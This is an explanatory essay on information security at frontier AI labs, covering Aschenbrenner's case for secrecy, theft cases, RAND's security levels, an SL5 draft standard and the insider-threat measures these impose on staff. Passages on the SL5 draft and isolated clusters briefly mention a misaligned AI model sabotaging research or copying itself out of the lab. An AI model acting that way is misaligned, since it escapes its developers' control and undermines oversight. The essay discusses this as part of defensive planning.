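# The case for locking down information at frontier AI labs, and what it means for internal dissent

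## Why security advocates want AI labs to keep more secrets

Frontier AI labs are the companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems. Since 2024, a group of security advocates has argued that these companies should guard their work about as closely as states guard military secrets. The advocates want to protect model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a finished AI model, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that researchers use to build better models. Employees carry much of that know-how in their heads, so any serious attempt to protect it has to cover whom a lab hires, what employees may see and whom they may talk to. Measures against foreign spies can therefore affect whether employees can still criticize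 their company or warn outsiders.

The best-known statement of the case is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness, published in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him as a researcher earlier that year. Much of what he writes about conditions inside the labs rests on his own word. He describes thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, almost no background checks, and researchers who discuss their work at San Francisco parties.

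### Why insights come before weights

Aschenbrenner's main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work of a person. He thought China would have gained little by stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, without the methods used to build it. The weights of an AGI would be much more valuable. But he thought the methods for building one were already taking shape in 2024, as labs looked for a way past the "data wall", the point at which they run out of internet text to train on. He concludes that labs need to protect their insights, which he calls "algorithmic secrets", against states years before they need to do the same for their weights. Work on weight security still has to start early because it requires new hardware and redesigned computing clusters.

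Better algorithms let a lab reach the same result with less computing power, and he puts the gain at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. That compounds to a factor of 10 over two years and 100 over four, so he estimates that a lab's secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the compute to a rival that lacked them. He guesses that American export controls on chips raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs about threefold. By those numbers, a Chinese lab that learned one year's worth of American insights would cancel the effect of the controls.

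The estimate holds only if a thief could use the stolen methods and would have been unlikely to discover them independently. Aschenbrenner defends the second assumption by pointing out that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances and that academic research no longer contributed much at the frontier.

### From espionage to a government project

The wider argument starts from what intelligence agencies can already do. Aschenbrenner lists what states and less capable attackers are known to have done: broken into an iPhone using only its phone number, infiltrated a nuclear weapons program whose computers had no outside connection, and stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He thinks the labs had not yet faced such an effort because China's leaders had not grasped what AGI would mean. He expects that once they do, AI will become the top priority of every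 intelligence agency in the world.

He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before an "intelligence explosion" in which such models rapidly build better successors. China could then run the same process even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He values that lead partly for the military advantage and partly for the time it provides. A lab with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He expects a breakneck race with no room for such caution if the lead is only one or two months.

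Aschenbrenner argues that a commons problem keeps labs from adequately protecting their secrets on their own. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for the sake of security loses ground to American competitors that do not, while the whole country benefits from keeping secrets from China. He adds that labs cannot avoid the slowdown by waiting, because the government will eventually demand a crackdown, and that extreme measures will slow research far more if labs have not already begun to tighten security.

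Aschenbrenner thinks AI labs could resist ordinary commercial espionage on their own by copying quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. A determined state would be harder to stop. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that if China made stealing AGI weights its first priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project could push the chance below 10%. A government can vet employees intensively, threaten prison for leaks and draw on agencies that know how state attackers work. For technical detail he refers readers to the research institute RAND, whose report on weight security grades defenses in five levels. His own proposals range from data centers with no outside network connection to strict controls on research staff.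 The expert's estimate is one anonymous person's judgment, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the government, from which the 22 million files were stolen, has an imperfect security record itself.

### Szilard, Fermi and the graphite measurements

Aschenbrenner's historical model is the physics of 1939 to 1941, as described in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission in case Germany used the results. Most resisted, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In the fall of 1940, Enrico Fermi finished measurements that suggested graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurements, but in the end he did not publish them.

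A few months later, in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe mismeasured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that graphite would not work. With no published American figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Situational Awareness says doomed the effort.

The story shows how withholding one result can matter. It is weaker evidence that secrecy decided the outcome, since the German army also chose in 1942 not to fund an industrial-scale bomb project, and a correct figure for graphite might not have changed that. The episode also differs from the AI case. Fermi's silence was valuable because the German physicists made their own mistake and did not correct it. If Bothe had measured accurately, the Germans would already have known what Fermi withheld.

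### Is slower research better if it stays secret?

Some people object that security would slow American labs too much. Aschenbrenner replies that the country is clearly better off with secret progress at 90% of full speed than with full-speed progress that China steals at once. His comparison, between a lead of 90% and no lead, assumes that theft is certain without security and impossible with it, and that China makes no progress of its own.

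A small model relaxes those assumptions. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let 1 be the progress American labs would make over some period without added security, and let *r* be the progress the rival would make by itself. In the model, theft eliminates the lead. Without added security, theft has probability *p*, so the expected lead is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Added security lowers that probability to *q* but reduces American progress by a tenth, so the expected lead becomes (1 − *q*)(0.9 − *r*). Added security increases the expected lead when the second expression is larger than the first. The table shows the value *p* must exceed for this to happen at three levels of security.

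| Rival's own progress (*r*) | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 or more | never | never | never |

When *q* is 0.3, security is worth the slowdown against a rival that makes no progress of its own if the chance of theft exceeds 37%. Against a rival that covers 80% of the distance unaided, the chance has to exceed 65%. The threshold is higher because the slowdown is subtracted from the lead, and a loss of 0.1 halves a lead of only 0.2.

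The columns also bear on Aschenbrenner's call for government help. A *q* of 0.6 is one reading of the expert's view that theft would remain likely after a private effort, and 0.05 fits the single-digit chance under a government project. Strong protection widens the range of cases in which security is worth the slowdown, but the table uses a 10% slowdown throughout, which Aschenbrenner offers as an example, not a measurement. Air-gapped data centers and compartments for every research team could easily slow research more than that. At a slowdown of 20%, a rival with *r* at 0.8 would match the lab even if nobody stole anything.

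Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore holds if theft is very likely and the rival cannot make much progress on its own. The model leaves out some benefits of security that don't depend on the size of the American lead over China, such as keeping a dangerous AI system away from terrorists.

### What has leaked since 2024

Aschenbrenner forecast that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

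The one theft that prosecutors have proved in court took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026); a later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. While still at Google, he became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

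In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice said the trial had shown this, citing his application to a Chinese talent program and his plans to assist two state-controlled entities. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for insufficient evidence but upheld the theft verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria saw no sign that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only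 that "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Ding received a prison sentence of one year less a day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions were an executive decision and add nothing to the court's findings. Ding is appealing his conviction.

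The case is limited evidence for the forecast, because Ding copied the files before Aschenbrenner wrote, and he took designs for computing infrastructure rather than model weights or a new training method. It is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's low opinion of lab security. Aschenbrenner considered Google probably the best defended of all, yet Ding removed files from it for a year. In Aschenbrenner's view, Google noticed only because Ding drew attention to himself by promoting startups in China.

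A second case, at OpenAI, remains an allegation. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder in the back of a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says he took no model weights, source code or customer data, and as of mid-October prosecutors had not alleged that any government directed him (Constantin, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, 2026).

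Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan photographed confidential files and uploaded others to Dropbox, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they also allege contact with the Saudi royal family and say a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, interception of oral communications. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. A court released him on bond in November, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. If prosecutors prove their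 account, it will support Aschenbrenner's claim that states other than China would target the labs, but it will not show that a breakthrough reached Beijing.

Rivals can also copy a model without an insider's help through distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, American law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of copying US labs' intellectual property in this way (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). No court has tested the accusation. Even if it is correct, vetting staff and compartmentalizing information would have done little to prevent the copying, because the answers leave the lab through the product it sells. The relevant defense would be to limit suspicious accounts.

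Chinese labs have also made and published advances of their own. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a paper on its R1 model, which described how it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make a model reason through problems at length. OpenAI had released its first model of that kind, o1, about four months earlier without disclosing the method. Reinforcement learning was one of the ways past the data wall that Aschenbrenner had hoped to deny China. DeepSeek may have worked the method out from published research and the knowledge that OpenAI had succeeded, though leaks or distillation may have helped. A leak would mean that *p* was high and security urgent, while independent discovery would mean that *r* was high and secrecy worth less.

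No public evidence confirms that the labs had leaked key breakthroughs to the Chinese state by June 2026. Advocates can fairly answer that skilled spies do not end up in court and that the known cases are the clumsy ones. Chhabria's ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But if advocates discount the lack of evidence this way, they cannot also treat it as support for their forecast. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said in 2024 that he assumed China was already downloading American AI research every night, a claim that remains unconfirmed.

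### Whether the security race adds to the danger

Some critics accept that spies are a threat but object to how Aschenbrenner describes it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), argued that even if nobody is racing yet, talk of a race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation between states harder. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argued that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. On this view, a locked-down, government-backed American project could cause the emergency its supporters want to prepare for.

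Government officials now also talk about a race. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest on a charge involving one hidden microphone, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative".

Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy keeps the race from becoming desperate. He expects China to recognize the importance of AGI whatever Americans say about it. He thinks the most dangerous situation is one in which two states are weeks apart and neither dares to slow down, and that theft creates this situation. He also gives reasons for security that don't depend on a race with China. Stolen weights could reach terrorists or North Korea, and an isolated computing cluster helps to contain a model that does not do what its developers intended. The critics' objection doesn't apply to these reasons. Hendrycks,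 Schmidt and Wang reject the contest for dominance but still want labs to keep weights away from rogue actors.

The part of the reply about China is weaker because it depends on how the leading lab uses its lead. A lead of a year or two makes the world safer only if the lab uses some of that time to be cautious, as in Aschenbrenner's example of six months of alignment research. A security program does not oblige a company to do this. The company could instead use the time to extend its lead, and the tighter its secrecy, the fewer people besides its employees would be able to tell.

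## How RAND's security levels work

The five-level scale that Aschenbrenner points readers to comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND wanted companies and governments to have a common way to describe which attackers a set of defenses would stop. The scale covers only the theft of weights. In July 2026, RAND published a second scale to cover algorithmic insights, which are much harder to guard.

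### From interviews to lists of defenses

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six came from national security agencies and six from the wider security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialized in insider threats.

The researchers listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, tampered equipment, break-ins and the bribery of staff. RAND based most entries on documented cases. For a few advanced methods, it relied on experts who said real cases existed but were not public.

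The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker. Each score represents the chance that the most capable attackers in a class would succeed in a single operation using that method against an average technology company with ordinary defenses. The published scores are a rough summary of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

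RAND mostly used these scores to place defenses on the scale. Each defense goes at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it is meant to block. If a method scores 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and 3 for the fourth, its countermeasure belongs at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods fit that general pattern, out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation, for example to add backup layers. A system needs two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

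The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Evidence on state operations is scarce, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores are therefore least certain for states, the attackers that worry Aschenbrenner most.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into numbered classes, called operational capacities, and gives each a rough limit on people, time and money. Each security level should stop attackers in the class with the same number and in all weaker classes.

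| Class and level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | What the defenses should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | $1,000 | Likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, SL2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Likely stop most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months; or an insider | $1 million; far less for an insider | Likely stop syndicates or insiders |
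| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Likely stop most standard state operations |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

A leading cyber power can run operations in both of the top classes, with more than 100 a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5, so the security level a lab needs depends on how badly a state wants its models. RAND is also more cautious about the top security level, saying that defenses at SL1 to SL4 would "likely" work but only that someone could "plausibly" claim SL5 defenses stop most attacks.

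SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and strong authentication. At SL3 a lab sharply reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and gives them access only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the lab needs them to serve customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

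### Where employees enter the scale

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 is the first level that covers them, and RAND puts "disgruntled employees" there in the same class as crime syndicates, terrorist organizations and industrial spies.

RAND puts insiders and criminal groups together at SL3 because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. An insider has much less money and expertise than a criminal group but starts with access that the group would have to gain. The two sets of defenses only partly overlap, so the SL3 list includes both. Limits on what an employee can copy, for example, work against both because they also hinder an outsider who has stolen that employee's password.

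Grouping disgruntled employees with criminals therefore doesn't imply that they are alike, but a lab that adopts the full SL3 list to keep out criminals will also set up an insider-threat program for its staff. The phrase "disgruntled employees" describes how people feel, so it can include a researcher who thinks her company is reckless but has no thought of taking a file.

RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is more precise about when an insider acts without authorization. He does so if he passes insights to an unauthorized party, whatever his reason and even if he had every right to know them himself.

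### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

RAND began with weights partly because they are easier to protect. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who use the model at work never need to copy them. A lab can keep them on a few servers and monitor every connection.

An idea can be in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories all at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. The attention mechanism of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) is one of the most important ideas in the field, yet it is compact enough that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could give it away.

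How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many employees need it, where they record it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Secrecy inside the company does little to prevent that inference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. That makes it more plausible that DeepSeek worked out the approach behind OpenAI's o1 without a leak.

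Stolen insights and stolen weights are also useful to different people. Whoever steals weights can run the model at once. A better training method can improve every later generation of models, but only if the thief or a buyer has enough chips, data and engineers to use it. The theft of insights therefore fits Aschenbrenner's concern about China better than his concern about terrorists, though some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team to apply to models that anyone can download.

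The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights and add to their security measures. A lab may choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. RAND carried over 38 attack methods and added six, for a total of 44. The additions include risks from former employees and attempts to draw information out of staff in conversation. The experts considered human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets, the most serious category. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs because they exploit carelessness rather than require skill.

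The main defense is compartmentalization, which begins as an informal habit at ISL2 and gets stricter at each higher level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at ISL1 and ISL2 and noticeable constraints at ISL3. They describe ISL4 and ISL5 as "a fundamentally different mode of operation". They also expect security to conflict with productivity more than it does when protecting model weights, because protecting what people know means restricting more of their daily work.

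### Who judged the costs

The 2026 scale is based on a smaller body of expert opinion. Ten people attended a two-day RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed remotely in their own time. RAND also conducted eight 45-minute interviews. Participants answered yes or no on whether attackers could use each method and whether defenses could counter it. RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' capability with the strength of the defenses to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Because so few people voted, a handful of answers could shift a score.

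Security specialists dominated the panel. RAND lists four participants for security engineering, four for security leadership, three for human-intelligence attacks, three for hardware security, and one each for AI research and AI safety. Such a panel is well suited to judging how secrets escape, but less suited to judging how tightly compartmentalizing information would affect research or staff's willingness to question decisions.

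The experts disagreed mainly about whether the benefits of strong measures justified those costs in a particular organization. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that the measures would be expensive. They also disagreed about soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The interviews for the 2024 report had produced a similar split, with the fiercest disputes about SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture.

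Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would probably need to do to protect a certain insight from a certain class of attacker. They take "no normative stance" on which insights labs should share and which they should secure, and they note that some could be published to advance science. The claim that labs ought to adopt ISL4 or ISL5 therefore needs an argument from outside RAND's reports, such as Aschenbrenner's, about what the secrets are worth and who is trying to steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do advise labs that might one day need the higher levels to start early, since secure buildings and vetting systems can take years to set up.

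### Where the labs stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic disputed how the paper characterized the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems.

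The reported level is close to an earlier estimate by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort to prepare for SL5. In May 2025 she thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). She called this her own estimate, and the 2026 reviews are not public, so comparing the two can't show whether the labs have progressed. By either account, the leading labs are below the levels designed for state attackers. If the reviews are right, OpenAI and Anthropic may also not fully meet the first level designed for insiders.

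Anthropic's published commitments have changed several times. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses its own scale, so the ASL-3 Security Standard is not the same as RAND's SL3. At first, the standard didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

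In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the company now argues some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them. This is the commons problem that Aschenbrenner described. An unofficial summary, *responsible scaling policy v3*, reports that Anthropic also cited RAND's statement that the strongest protection was not yet possible. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the industry recommendations name SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

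The same blogger reads the policy as requiring Anthropic's own security to cover insiders. However, Faisal reports that in August 2026 the company described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Both can be true if the policy covers only less sophisticated insiders. In its August report, Anthropic also conceded that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and said that no frontier developer met the standard.

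Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The company directed the recommendation at the whole field and said its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework described security controls in the company's own terms.

### A draft standard for SL5

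RAND's lists show roughly what SL5 involves but are not detailed enough to build from. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to supply the missing detail. About 100 engineers and security specialists from labs, government and data-center companies take part in its technical work. Its first product is a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic.

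The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research, which is when Aschenbrenner most fears a theft.

The design has two layers. Researchers work on a network with no outside connection, in rooms built largely to the US government's rules for secret intelligence. Within this network, small "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights from leaving even if every other defense fails. Experiments run outside the enclaves, where researchers can use new code without waiting for a full human review.

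Thiergart and colleagues want to protect more than RAND did in 2024, including research and software that could help a rival build comparable models, and they aim to prevent sabotage as well as theft. They also count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. For human staff, they propose in the draft five tiers of vetting and monitoring.

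### Can any lab keep out a determined state?

Some security practitioners think SL5 can't be achieved. At least one of RAND's interviewees held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A model in daily use has to remain accessible to machines and some people, and an attacker with 1,000 experts and several years can keep looking for a way in. Skeptics add that full isolation would nearly shut a lab down, so companies will adopt weaker substitutes and call them equivalent. They think effort would be better spent preparing for the consequences of theft.

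Defenders of the scale reply that RAND's definition of SL5 allows for some successful attacks. Thiergart told her audience in 2025 that labs could at least make attacks "a lot more expensive". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the level, which treats today's shortfall as an engineering problem. Partial progress toward SL5 could also help, because defenses that fail against a billion-dollar operation may still stop a $10 million one, and states carry out far more of those.

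Another objection is that a company can follow every rule on a list and still lose its weights by a route the list doesn't cover. RAND partly anticipated this. It defines each level by the attackers a system would stop, says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and at SL4 expects labs to test their security by trying to steal their own weights. But an auditor can check whether a lab has installed a control much more easily than whether a foreign intelligence service has been inside its network for two years, so a lab's claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 will mostly rest on evidence that it has installed the controls. The objection applies more strongly to the Task Force's draft, which is written as additions to a US government catalog of security controls.

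The reply is weakest on personnel. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting tiers the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances and leave open whether that is enough for SL5. Adopting the government's own system would bring other problems. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programs would reduce productivity too much.

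## What insider-threat programs, vetting and compartments require of staff

RAND's security levels range from requirements that many technology companies already place on employees to rules that resemble an intelligence agency's. The measures for protecting weights place the most demands on the few people who can reach the files, while those for protecting insights apply to anyone who knows a valuable method, which at a research company may be a large share of the technical staff.

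### Confidentiality agreements and need-to-know

At ISL1, employees with access to insights sign nondisclosure agreements that explicitly cover those insights and related design and evaluation material, but the lab learns nothing new about the employees at this stage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the agreements as a supplement to technical controls.

At ISL2, managers and team leads decide who needs to see sensitive research. The default is not to share, and anyone who wants wider access has to give a reason. When people leave, the lab cuts off their access, takes back its devices, confirms that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of what they signed. Researchers also get training on how outsiders may try to steal their work, and the lab provides a way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without reprisal. To protect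 weights, SL2 also requires the security team to send staff fake phishing messages and retrain those who fall for them.

### Screening and behavioral monitoring

At the third level, the lab starts collecting information about its employees. RAND's SL3 includes background checks on all staff and extensive screening every six months for people who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. ISL3 covers only new hires in relevant roles, such as security and insight-heavy research. RAND does not say which findings should rule a person out, so the lab would have to decide.

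Once staff start work, software records each person's normal activity. It raises an alert when someone finds a new way into a compartment or suddenly opens far more data than usual, and an investigator reviews the alert. Other tools detect sensitive files leaving the company and limit copying, printing and screenshots. Those limits would have hindered Ding, who got Google's source files out by pasting them into a notes app. The lab also randomly checks desks, devices and document handling, and keeps the results to spot recurring problems and decide who needs training.

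Compartments become formal at ISL3. Each has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own nondisclosure agreement, which sets out consequences for sharing the compartment's information with anyone outside it, including colleagues.

Employees are also expected to watch each other. SL3 includes training on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior. RAND justifies this by citing a US Department of Defense report, which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

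That figure covers only the guilty, and a lab would also need to know how often colleagues find innocent behavior concerning. Suppose a company of 5,000 people has five thieves, and colleagues report two of them along with 1% of everyone else. The security team then has about 52 reports, 50 of them about innocent people. Reporting can still be worthwhile, but only if the investigators are good at clearing innocent people.

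RAND suggests the lab may also warn employees that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files or systems, even if it results from negligence. Having employees sign a statement about this appears to improve compliance.

### Surveillance and disclosure

At SL4, the insider-threat program has two tiers. The first covers everyone with access to the company's network or code, and matches the US government's policy for people who handle classified data. The second covers those with direct access to the weights, and is similar to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. It includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests, though it concedes that their power to predict misconduct is unclear, and says at least some kinds deter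 it.

For insights, the biggest change at ISL4 is that the lab's insider-risk program correlates building-entry logs, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings, the content of communications, and records of who contacted whom. At ISL3 a lab might know that a researcher copied a file, while at ISL4 it could also know what she wrote to a colleague that evening and where she went the following week. A designated security team reviews significant departures from the normal pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not specify a standard of proof or a way for the employee to contest a finding.

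ISL4 also covers parts of employees' lives outside work. Employees with access to the most sensitive insights must tell the insider-risk team about any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. The lab reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive research. Staff need approval for international travel and can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Guards may search their bags and clothing when they leave a secure area. People in powerful technical roles must take vacations, partly so that a stand-in can notice anything wrong.

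A lab can also set a canary trap, giving different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, parameter setting or document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. But some researchers will be reading details the lab has deliberately altered, and one of them could waste an experiment as a result.

### Clearance and life on site

At ISL5, only people cleared under a single country's system may see certain insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give cleared US persons as an example and rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. If the lab relies on government clearances, officials outside the company decide who can do the work.

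Staff in the most sensitive compartments are limited to one compartment or a closely related set, and may have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving to another. They can't work on insights remotely or discuss them outside approved areas. The lab may forbid trips to places or events where it thinks a foreign intelligence service could recruit them. It might also require them to live on or next to the site, which would limit "unsupervised contact opportunities" and make them easier to oversee and protect.

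These rules are justified partly as protection for staff, because people who hold valuable secrets are targets for blackmail and threats. RAND's SL5 measures for securing model weights include bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and for employees who handle sensitive material.

### How Dr. Chen gets an answer

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a fictional company to show how compartments affect an ordinary request. One team has developed a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen works on another team, which selects training data. To decide what to collect next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

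With no compartments, she asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack, and the colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company logs the exchange and keeps the recipe in a central repository, but any employee who can log in can still read it.

At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who contacts the lead of the training team. The lead gives her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe.

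By ISL3, the training team has become a compartment called ALPINE, and Chen's team has become one called SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner authorizes a transfer, and a researcher cleared for ALPINE prepares a summary that leaves out the techniques. The summary is sent through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique mark, and the system tags any document she writes using it, which restricts where she can send her own work.

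At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators not cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on removable media at a physical handoff point.

Chen gets an answer at every level, and a thief who broke into her account would get less as the level rises. The example doesn't show how long she waits or what happens if the summary is wrong. From ISL2 onward she can't check the summary against the recipe, and at ISL5 she can't simply ask its writers what they meant. The writers have to guess which details matter for another team's decision. A compartment can keep a correction from a lab's own researchers, as Fermi's secrecy kept one from Bothe.

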